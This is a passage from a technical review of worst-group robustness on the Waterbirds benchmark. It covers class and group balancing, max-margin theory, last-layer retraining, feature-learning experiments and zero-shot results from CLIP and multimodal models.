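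In this model, a classifier that uses the background has an average error of 1.6% on images with the training proportions, compared with 4.7% for the best classifier that ignores it. Using the background when the bird is ambiguous therefore maximizes average accuracy on the training distribution, which is roughly ERM's objective. Achieving high worst-group accuracy means accepting a higher average error on images with these proportions, unless the network gets better at recognizing birds.

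### Correcting a trained network

If a network's score approximates these log-odds, the same bird should score 5.88 lower on land than on water (4.13 plus 1.75). In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar found consistent shifts between the scores of different groups in networks trained with ERM. They proposed two corrections that leave the learned features unchanged.

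One correction uses a different decision threshold for each background. By the calculation above, the ideal correction would lower the score required for "waterbird" by 4.13 on land and raise it by 1.75 on water. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing the thresholds on validation images. The training images would help little, because a network that already classifies all of them correctly provides no evidence of which threshold is better.

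The other correction subsamples the larger groups and retrains the network's last layer on the resulting data. In these experiments, correcting a trained network was competitive with changing the training method. Larger models could also have lower error on the worst group after the correction, whereas they had higher error in the 2020 experiments with reweighting. This suggests that much of the ERM network's failure comes from how it combines its features, not from an inability to distinguish the birds.

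Unlike group DRO and last-layer retraining, threshold correction requires someone to know the background of every new image.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, report that retraining the last layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on an equal number of Waterbirds images from each group raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88%. The one-number model, fitted to the initial 63%, predicts about 95% after balancing. The thresholds could therefore account for most of the improvement, but the real network makes more than twice as many mistakes as the model predicts.

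They repeated the comparison after reducing the network's 2,048 features to four principal components, which captured about 99% of the variation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66% to 89%, almost the same improvement as before. A linear classifier with four inputs has almost no room to memorize individual images, so reduced memorization in the final layer can't be the main reason subsampling helps at this stage. The experiment doesn't rule out memorization in the earlier layers, which the researchers had already trained on the full dataset.

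### Balancing the data during training

Researchers can also balance the data before training the whole network. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared four balancing methods against ERM, *Just Train Twice* and group DRO. They balanced either the classes or the groups, by subsampling or by reweighting, which they did by drawing rare examples more often.

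For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times, training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for up to 360 epochs. They chose the settings and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The worst-group test accuracies on Waterbirds were as follows, with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets:

| Method | Group labels used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
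|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% (1.0) |
| *Just Train Twice* | No | 85.6% (0.2) |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% (0.7) |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% (1.7) |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% (1.6) |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% (1.1) |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% (3.4) |

Balancing the groups worked better than balancing the classes, as the calculation predicts, but the improvements over ERM were small. When fitted to ERM's 85.5%, the one-number model predicts about 91% with balanced classes and 98% with balanced groups. Class reweighting achieved almost none of the predicted improvement, and group subsampling achieved less than a third.

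The ERM baseline here is far better than the 60% to 73% in most other papers, so this isn't a clean test of the thresholds. Selecting a network by its worst-group accuracy favours one with similar accuracy on the two minority groups, and such a network may already have corrected for the unequal classes. The tuned ERM network in *Just Train Twice* fits this explanation, since its accuracies on the two minority groups differed by only 0.7 points. The twofold difference in the worked example is therefore not a fixed property of Waterbirds.

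Class subsampling had a lower worst-group accuracy than ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it might by chance select no images from the worst group. That is practically impossible on Waterbirds, because class subsampling keeps all 56 waterbirds on land and 1,113 of the 3,682 landbirds, and about 56 of the landbirds it keeps will be on water.

The loss of the other 128 landbirds on water is a more likely cause. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, and they found the same poor result for class subsampling on Waterbirds with three families of pretrained networks. Class reweighting and class subsampling lead to the same thresholds in the log-odds calculation, but their results differ by 3.7 points in the table above, so the number of distinct images in a group matters as well as the group's weight.

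On CelebA, by contrast, LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling improved worst-group accuracy. The larger class, people without blond hair, has almost as many men as women, so subsampling it doesn't deplete a rare group. All 1,387 blond men remain, and they make up a larger share of the training data.

### Class balancing over long training

LaBonte and colleagues also tested what happens when they train until the loss is very small instead of stopping early to protect the worst group. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network than ResNet-50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments.

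On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under class reweighting collapsed during training until it was no better than without balancing, whether the smaller class was sampled more often or its loss was multiplied. The proposed explanation is overfitting on the smallest group in the smaller class, such as blond men, because each of its examples gets extra weight throughout a long training run. The collapse also fits the earlier theory that reweighting loses its effect in large networks trained for a long time.

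They do not report such a collapse on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by only 3.3 to 1. The corresponding ratios are 5.7 on CelebA and 7.9 on CivilComments. Class reweighting averaged a worst-group accuracy of 79.9% on Waterbirds over three runs.

They then combined the two ways of balancing in a mixture method, which first discards part of the larger class and then reweights what remains. The best version on Waterbirds kept two landbirds for every waterbird, which leaves about 111 landbirds on water instead of 56. It reached 81.1%, the best result among the class-balancing methods they compared, but only 1.2 points above reweighting alone.

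When the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues were repeated with balanced classes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved more clearly with model size. Some of the earlier disagreement about large models may therefore come from unequal class sizes.

Group balancing was also sensitive to training length in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues. The best group-reweighted network for Waterbirds trained for three epochs with a weight decay of 1, while the best group-subsampled network trained for about 175 epochs with a weight decay of 0.01. When they excluded early stopping and strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 12 points for group reweighting but only 1.5 points for group subsampling.

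They point out that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because the network sees the whole rare group but only part of the common ones. The resemblance is loose on Waterbirds. If an epoch consists of 4,795 draws, then after three epochs the network will have seen about 64% of the landbirds on land, and each waterbird on land about 64 times.

### Extreme examples and the max-margin boundary

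The log-odds calculation describes a classifier that estimates probabilities well, but a max-margin classifier depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues asked why discarding data would help a max-margin classifier. Standard learning theory does not explain why, because it bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits the training data. Discarding examples allows more classifiers to fit, so the bound can only get worse.

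Researchers used extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to analyse the max-margin classifier that training approaches. If each bird is described by one number, this classifier's boundary lies halfway between the most waterbird-like landbird and the most landbird-like waterbird. The larger class usually contains the more extreme example, which pushes the boundary towards the smaller class.

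For normally distributed values, the typical extreme among *n* examples lies at

$$U(n) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

standard deviations from the average. With the Waterbirds counts, this is 3.46 for the 3,682 landbirds and 3.12 for the 1,113 waterbirds. The boundary moves by half the difference, about 0.17 standard deviations, so that it misclassifies more waterbirds. In the one-number model, the unequal classes moved the threshold by 0.38 standard deviations (1.20 divided by 3.14). Class imbalance therefore still harms waterbirds in the max-margin limit, but by this estimate less than it does a classifier that estimates probabilities.

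Unequal group sizes also change the direction of the boundary. The most extreme of 3,498 landbirds on land is typically 3.44 standard deviations from the average, compared with only 2.10 for the most extreme of 56 waterbirds on land. This difference tilts the boundary towards the background feature, the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described. The new analysis shows which distributions produce it.

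In the theorem for groups, the background moves each group's average by a distance ψ in one direction or the other. If the extremes of the large and small groups differ by more than 2ψ plus some small terms, the max-margin classifier approaches the one that training without minority examples would produce. Subsampling to equal group sizes then gives a lower worst-group error.

The theorem's strongest conclusion would require ψ to be below about 0.67 standard deviations for Waterbirds, because the difference in extremes with the dataset's counts is 1.34. Forest and water probably differ by more than that in a network's features, so the conclusion would not apply and the boundary would tilt only part of the way.

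The shape of the distribution also matters. If the values are spread evenly over a fixed range, a large group and a moderately small one have nearly the same extremes, so the boundary stays where it should be and discarding data brings no benefit. Chaudhuri and colleagues checked whether this applies to Waterbirds by plotting each group along the direction in which the network's features vary most. The groups' tails didn't look like those of a uniform distribution. This supports the explanation, but a plot can't show how much of the improvement from subsampling comes from the tails.

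The theorem for groups assumes classes of equal size, so it predicts the same error for both minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Only the separate result for classes of unequal size treats the two groups differently.

### Separating the effects of bird, background and class size

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give a formula that separates the contributions of the core and spurious features to worst-group error. They first average the network's features over each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background is the core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The difference between the averages for the same kind of bird on land and on water is the spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spu}}$. With β for the weights of the final layer, the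 formula is

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{spu}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{spu}}\rVert_\Sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{cor}(\beta, \Delta_{\text{core}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{core}}\rVert_\Sigma\right)$$

when a minority group is the worst. Here cor measures how closely the final layer's weights align with a direction, and the norm measures the length of that direction using the covariance Σ of the features. An expression of this form arises when the features are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. The error rises if the final layer relies more on the background difference and falls if it relies more on the bird difference.

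The formula has no term for class size, so it can't explain why one minority group does worse than the other. An offset *t* in favour of "landbird" supplies what is missing. Writing *s* and *c* for the spurious and core terms before they are halved, the error becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2} - \tfrac{c}{2} + t\right) \text{ for waterbirds on land,} \qquad \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2} - \tfrac{c}{2} - t\right) \text{ for landbirds on water}$$

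For the majority groups, the sign of *s* changes. Fitting these expressions to the four error rates in the worked example gives *c*/2 = 1.34, *s*/2 = 0.81 and *t* = 0.39. This is again arithmetic, and neither the offset nor the fitted values come from Park and colleagues. Removing individual terms shows what each contributes:

| Terms included | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
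| All | 44% | 18% |
| Without the class offset | 30% | 30% |
| Without the background term | 17% | 4% |
| Bird term only | 9% | 9% |

The fit isn't exact, since the observed errors were 40% and 21%, but it suggests that the background causes most of the errors in both groups, while the class offset causes the difference between them. The fitted offset of 0.39 is close to the 0.38 that the class sizes imply in the one-number model. Still, a single classifier can't establish the cause, because having fewer training images of waterbirds on land could produce a similar offset.

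Park and colleagues used their formula to design a training penalty. Their method trains on the worst group's loss, penalizes reliance on the spurious direction and rewards reliance on the core direction. It reached 91.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO and 69.1% for ERM. The two baseline figures come from Yang and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues reported a much higher 91.4% for group DRO in 2019, so the method's advantage over group DRO is uncertain.

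Worst-group accuracy was also lower when the spurious term was larger and higher when the core term was larger, as the formula predicts. The penalties may contribute little to the method's accuracy. On coloured digits with a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 72.8% with both penalties and 70.7% with neither, so training on the worst group's loss accounted for most of the accuracy there.

### Errors that remain after balancing

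Classifiers still make mistakes even when the groups are balanced. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1% after group subsampling and 88% after refitting the final layer on balanced groups. Idrissi and colleagues found a gap between training and test worst-group accuracy for every method on every dataset, whatever the strength of regularization. Some networks fitted every training image in the worst group, so they must have memorized at least some of those images.

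Balancing the classes doesn't fully remove the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. The log-odds calculation predicts equal errors in the two minority groups once the classes are balanced. But LaBonte and colleagues found that, after class balancing, the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups was larger for waterbirds than for landbirds in all three training runs.

One proposed explanation is that the features of minority groups are more spread out. For each group, researchers computed the covariance matrix of the features entering the final layer and took its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. On Waterbirds, this variance was at least as large for the minority group as for the majority group of the same class in every run. A wider spread would cause more errors by putting more examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

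The evidence for this explanation is limited. The class with the larger accuracy gap also had the larger ratio of eigenvalues in only two of the three Waterbirds runs. Estimates from 56 images with hundreds of features also tend to overstate the largest eigenvalue, so the small sample may account for some of the apparent spread.

A shortage of distinct images could be a simpler explanation for the remaining difference. There are 56 images of waterbirds on land and more than three times as many of landbirds on water. Reweighting gives the 56 images more influence but doesn't add new birds, poses or forests. Mislabelled species may cause further errors that no balancing method can correct.

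The counts also can't explain why so many birds are ambiguous to the network. In the one-number model, raising the separation between the classes from 3.14 to 6 standard deviations would cut the error on waterbirds on land from 40% to about 1%, even with the original training proportions. The imbalance causes so many errors only because the network uses weak evidence from the bird.

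## What the network has learned about the bird when it answers wrongly, 2022 to 2025

A network that labels a waterbird on land as a landbird may never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this but given the background more weight. In the first case it needs better features, and in the second it only needs to reweight the features it has. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues tried to tell the two cases apart by removing the background from the test images.

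### Birds on a grey background

They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They made the 100% version by discarding every image whose background didn't match. They trained a fourth network on birds pasted onto plain grey. The table gives each network's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against grey.

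| Training images | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with a 100% correlation between bird type and background had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, and it got most images in its worst group wrong. On grey backgrounds, it recognized birds about as well as the network trained without any correlation. By this test, the networks had learned to recognize the birds and were failing because of the background.

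The network in the last row trained only on grey images, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was only 75.2%. Unfamiliar scenery can apparently confuse a network without any spurious correlation, so the last row calls for some caution. The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both networks trained on birds in front of real scenery. They differ by 18 points on ordinary images and by one point on grey.

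In the reversed task, where the network classified the background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at 95% correlation and 36.1% at 100%, and it rose to about 93% in both cases when the researchers removed the birds. These figures are almost the same as for the original task. This similarity is hard to explain by simplicity bias, because a network should rely little on the bird if the background is much easier to learn. Pretraining on ImageNet may have made the two about equally easy to learn.

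### Scores that add up

To see how the network combines the two features, Kirichenko and colleagues compared its scores on each full image, on the bird alone and on the background alone. The scores were roughly additive:

$$s(\text{bird on background}) \approx s(\text{bird alone}) + s(\text{background alone})$$

They call this *logit additivity*; logits are a network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. The scores for the bird alone also followed the full score more closely than those for the background did. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) similarly reports that, in a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, the bird had higher measured salience than either the background or the watermark.

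The log-odds calculation above has the same form, with one term for the bird and one for the background. Suppose the bird contributes 3 in favour of "waterbird". With the Waterbirds counts, a land background should contribute −4.13, of which −1.20 comes from the unequal class sizes. The total is −1.13, so the answer is "landbird". If a grey background leaves only the −1.20 from class sizes, the total is 1.80 and the answer is correct.

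The one-number model from that calculation also predicts an accuracy of about 93% for waterbirds on a grey background, which carries no information. This prediction comes from fitting the model to the 73.8% in the table and assuming that the worst group was waterbirds on land. The observed accuracy was 93.7%. The agreement may be partly luck, but it means that a network can distinguish birds well and still misclassify many waterbirds on land because it weights the background according to the training counts.

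### Decoding the harder half of a joined image

The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned about birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights on images made by joining two halves. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the spurious feature. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on similar images ignore the harder half.

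When the top half of the image always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. To find out whether the network still represented the bottom half, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the inputs of its final layer, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. At correlations of 95% and 99% between the top half and the label, the regression was almost as accurate as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it still did well when the bottom half showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars or trucks.

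Features learned for one kind of picture often work for another, so a decoder can succeed even if the network learned nothing from the part of the image being decoded. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the top halves only and then fitted a decoder for the bottom halves. It reached 92.5% accuracy on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. Decoders for the networks trained at 95% and 99% correlation beat the control on all three. At 100% correlation, only the digits decoder beat it, with 99% accuracy, so the clothes and vehicles give no evidence that the network learned anything from the bottom half. The evidence for learning is much stronger at 95%, the correlation in Waterbirds.

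Strong correlations also harmed the features in a test with coloured digits, although less than they harmed the answers. At 95% correlation, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. At 100% correlation, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%.

### Retraining the last layer

If the network has learned the bird, new weights in the final layer should be enough to correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method *deep feature reweighting*. For Waterbirds, it works as follows:

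1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Discard the final layer and pass the validation images through the rest, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Rescale each of these features to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Keep all the images from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others. With 133 images per group, this gives 532.
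4. Fit a logistic regression to these images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

With $e(x)$ for the features of image *x* and labels *y* of 1 or −1, step 4 finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\hat{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{D}} \ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,(w\cdot e(x)+b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{D}$ is the balanced set. The penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, which matters because there are almost four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Its strength λ is the only setting to tune, and the researchers chose it by fitting on one half of the validation set and testing on the other.

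Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% reported for group DRO. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

Worst-group accuracy after retraining hardly depended on how badly the original network did. Across eight combinations of training settings, it ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterward. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned about birds.

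The comparison between last-layer retraining and group DRO is somewhat uneven because group DRO uses the validation images only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining fits its weights to them. The validation images include more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labelled images should use them for fitting too.

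### Why new images work better than training images

Menon and colleagues had earlier retrained the last layer on training images. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the two sources of data, and also tried leaving the minority groups out of the first stage of training (in CelebA, the only group left out was blond men). The table gives worst-group accuracies averaged over five runs.

| Images used to train the features | Images used to fit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
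|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | No retraining | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| All training images | Balanced training images | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Training images without minority groups | Balanced training images | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| All training images | Balanced validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Their explanation is that a network produces different features for images it has memorized than for new images of the same kind. A last layer fitted to the 56 memorized waterbirds on land therefore learns weights suited to features that it won't meet in testing. Plots of the features showed this shift for the minority groups when the network had trained on them, but not when it hadn't. The explanation also fits the small improvements that Delzer and Bender found when they retrained on images the network already classified perfectly.

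The CelebA figures support this well. Removing images of blond men from the first stage of training and using them only to fit the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.3 points, with no new data. The same change made no difference on Waterbirds, so the advantage of validation images there may come largely from having 133 images per group instead of 56.

The third row also contains the paper's strongest evidence that the features are good. Retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of the Waterbirds network trained without minority groups from 31.9% to 89.9% without changing its features.

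How the researchers balanced the training images mattered more than where the images came from. Retraining reached only 76.5% on Waterbirds when they kept all the training images and drew from each group equally often instead of subsampling. The two versions also differ in regularization, but the gap fits the earlier theory on reweighting and subsampling.

### How few minority images are enough

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked whether the retraining data has to be balanced. They replaced some of the worst-group images in a balanced set with majority images of the same class, keeping the total constant. Averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, retraining with a quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the improvement over ERM. On Waterbirds, the results became erratic when less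 than 20% of the worst-group images remained, which was fewer than ten images.

They then retrained on held-out data while balancing only the classes, which requires no background labels:

| Last layer fitted with | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% |

On Waterbirds, balancing the classes worked as well as balancing the groups, but the validation backgrounds there are already balanced, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, where the validation set isn't balanced, using gender labels added another 13 points.

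LaBonte and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the original training data. They trained a network on 95% of it and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes each time. On Waterbirds, 5% is about 240 images, and only about three of those would be waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy still improved substantially on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, by up to 17 points compared with training on everything, but it fell on MultiNLI. Both parts of the data contain the same correlation, and the researchers leave open why retraining helped. One cause could be the mismatch between images the network was fitted to and new ones, because the 5% are new to the network.

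In another variant, they fine-tuned the last layer on held-out examples that the network had misclassified. On MultiNLI, accuracy on these examples sometimes stayed at 0%. They take this as evidence that some mistakes can't be corrected without changing the features.

### What makes the features better

Last-layer retraining can also be used to compare the features that networks have learned. If two networks' last layers are retrained on the same balanced data, any remaining difference in worst-group accuracy should come from their features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used this method in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to compare training methods, architectures and kinds of pretraining.

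Group DRO improved the last layer much more than the features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90% for group DRO. No robust training method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points after retraining on any of the six datasets. Retraining didn't improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layers were probably already close to optimal.

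In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues needed a strong weight penalty or early stopping to make group DRO work. Izmailov and colleagues later found that neither consistently improved the features, and that networks trained with no weight penalty were among the best after retraining. Regularization therefore appears to help mainly by keeping the last layer from relying on the background.

The choice of network and pretraining mattered far more. In 78 networks trained on Waterbirds, average accuracy was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy before retraining, and many networks with quite different averages had a worst-group accuracy near 20%. After retraining, the relation was nearly linear, so the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy. The best, at 97.2%, was ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection. Transformers,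 which process an image as a sequence of patches, showed no particular advantage over convolutional networks.

Data augmentation had mixed effects. Random erasing, which blanks out a block of each training image, made the bird features worse. The researchers suggest that a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which would lead the network to rely on the background.

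They also trained a last layer to predict the background from the features of ordinary ERM networks, and it reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy. The features therefore contained about as much usable information about the background as about the bird. Retraining the last layer leaves the background information in the features but gives it less weight.

### Where the bird features come from

A network can only lose the bird to the background if it has features for birds, and on Waterbirds most of these seem to come from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out either the pretraining or the fine-tuning. These are the worst-group accuracies after they retrained the last layer on validation images:

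| Features from | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then fine-tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Training from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

A ResNet-50 trained without any images from the Waterbirds training set did almost as well as one trained with them. Fine-tuning a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k raised its worst-group accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes, and advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

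A network trained on Waterbirds without pretraining did fail to learn to recognize the birds. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and retraining raised it only to 53.9%, little better than guessing. The grey-background result therefore shows only that fine-tuning on a correlated dataset preserves knowledge of birds, not that ERM on that dataset produces that knowledge.

CelebA is better evidence that ERM can learn a core feature despite a correlation. Its training set is much larger, large enough that a network without pretraining reached 85.0% after retraining, well above the result from ImageNet features alone.

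### When training damages the core feature

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, asked when ERM learns the core feature well enough for retraining to work. Their answer depends on two kinds of noise. Core noise, with variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, is the part of the label that the core feature can't predict. Spurious noise, with variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, is the part of the spurious feature that the label doesn't determine. At test time, the spurious feature no longer depends on the label and consists only of this noise.

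They studied a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. Its training loss is lowest when it divides its weight between the two features, with a share α on the core feature:

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

If both are equally noisy, each gets half. If the core feature has twice the standard deviation of noise, its share is only 0.2.

Suppose the network stores this mixture as a single feature, so that the last layer can only make the whole mixture larger or smaller. To give the core feature its full weight of 1, retraining has to divide by α. The spurious feature then gets a weight of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which equals $\eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. Since this feature is now pure noise, the test error becomes

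$$\text{error} = \left(1+\frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}\right)\times \text{lowest possible error}$$

Ye and colleagues proved that this is an upper limit for their network at the end of training when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. When the core noise is larger, they proved a lower limit on the error, and this limit can be far above the best possible error. They place Waterbirds in the favourable case, with core noise of 0% and spurious noise of 5%.

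To test the theory, they flipped up to 10% of the Waterbirds labels while keeping the spurious noise at 5%. They refitted the last layer on validation images, which also had flipped labels, and tested it on images with correct labels. The pretrained features in the table are the principal components of the ImageNet network's output. The groups here are the two backgrounds instead of the usual four combinations of bird and background, so the accuracies aren't comparable with those above.

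| Labels flipped | Features after ERM | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% |

Fine-tuning helped slightly with clean labels and did harm once the core noise exceeded the spurious noise. The flipped validation labels can't explain the harm, since they didn't hurt the pretrained features. But wrong training labels also give a network more examples to memorize, which could damage its features regardless of the background. Joined images provide a better test, because Ye and colleagues varied the two kinds of noise separately in them. At a fixed level of core noise, ERM's benefit shrank as the spurious feature became more reliable, as the theory predicts.

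Their remedy is to keep some pretrained features frozen and train the rest with ERM. With a quarter of the features frozen and 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary ERM. With clean labels, freezing lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

### Features that mix the bird and the background

The derivation above assumed that one feature mixes both signals. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) argues that this happens in real image networks and limits what last-layer retraining can do. It traces much of the mixing to *global average pooling*, the step just before the final layer in a ResNet. Up to that point, the network keeps a grid of values for each feature, one for each part of the image. Pooling replaces the grid with its average:

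$$e_k(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} F_k(p)$$

where $F_k(p)$ is the strength of feature *k* at position *p*, and *P* is the number of positions. A feature that responds to smooth, pale areas might respond to a gull's wing and also to open water. After pooling, the last layer sees only the total and can't raise the weight of the wing without raising that of the water.

Pooling may also explain why the bird and the background make additive contributions to the score. Because pooling takes an average and the last layer is linear, the score is a sum over positions. If the values at the bird's positions depend mostly on the bird and the others mostly on the scenery, the score splits into a bird part and a background part. Additive scores therefore don't imply that the network has separate features for the two. The paper's proposed method replaces the plain average with a learned weighting of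 positions, fitted together with the last layer, so that it can select the bird before pooling mixes it with the background.

Results on other datasets also suggest that retraining only the last layer has limits. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images whose backgrounds had been randomly swapped, the share of test images it assigned to the background's class instead of the object's fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%. In a test of whether networks classify by shape or by texture, retraining the last layer on images without their usual textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded from tests on medical data that the method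 can improve accuracy on the worst groups but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

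## Newer models and doubts about the benchmark, 2022 to 2026

Last-layer retraining works on Waterbirds largely because networks pretrained on ImageNet already have good features for birds. Since 2023, researchers have tested models trained on far more images, which might have even better features. These models were not trained on the Waterbirds images, so they couldn't learn from them that water goes with waterbirds, but they still do much worse on the minority groups. Other researchers have questioned the benchmark itself, because it contains mislabelled species and ranks training methods differently from some other benchmarks.

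### Models that never trained on Waterbirds

CLIP is a family of models trained on millions of images with their captions. One network turns each image into a vector, another does the same for each caption, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. CLIP can then classify images "zero-shot", meaning without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model chooses the class *c* whose caption vector $T_c$ is most similar to the image vector $I(x)$:

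$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\, \langle I(x), T_c \rangle$$

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, measured the accuracy of two CLIP models on each Waterbirds group. One used a ResNet-50 for images and the other a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14. *SpurLens* (2025) reports the same measurements for Qwen and LLaVA, two language models that accept images, which were asked whether there was a waterbird in the image. None of the four models in the table was trained on Waterbirds. The lowest accuracy in each row is in bold.

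| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.4% | **44.9%** | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.3% | 90.2% | **34.0%** | 55.6% |
| Qwen | 96.0% | **64.0%** | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 77.4% | **13.2%** | 59.3% |

All four models recognize both kinds of bird less often on the unusual background. Accuracy is 9 to 49 points lower for landbirds on water than on land, and 13 to 46 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water. For two of the models, the worst group is landbirds on water, whereas networks trained on the dataset typically do worst on waterbirds on land.

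Results from 2026 are similar. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for a zero-shot CLIP model with a ConvNeXt image network. Two methods that adjust the model without any labels from the dataset raised this to 59.2% and 64.9%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* compares three zero-shot models with a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds with ERM:

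| Model | Trained on Waterbirds | Accuracy on all test images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | No | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| SAM 3 | No | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| CLIP | No | 60.0% | 31.5% |

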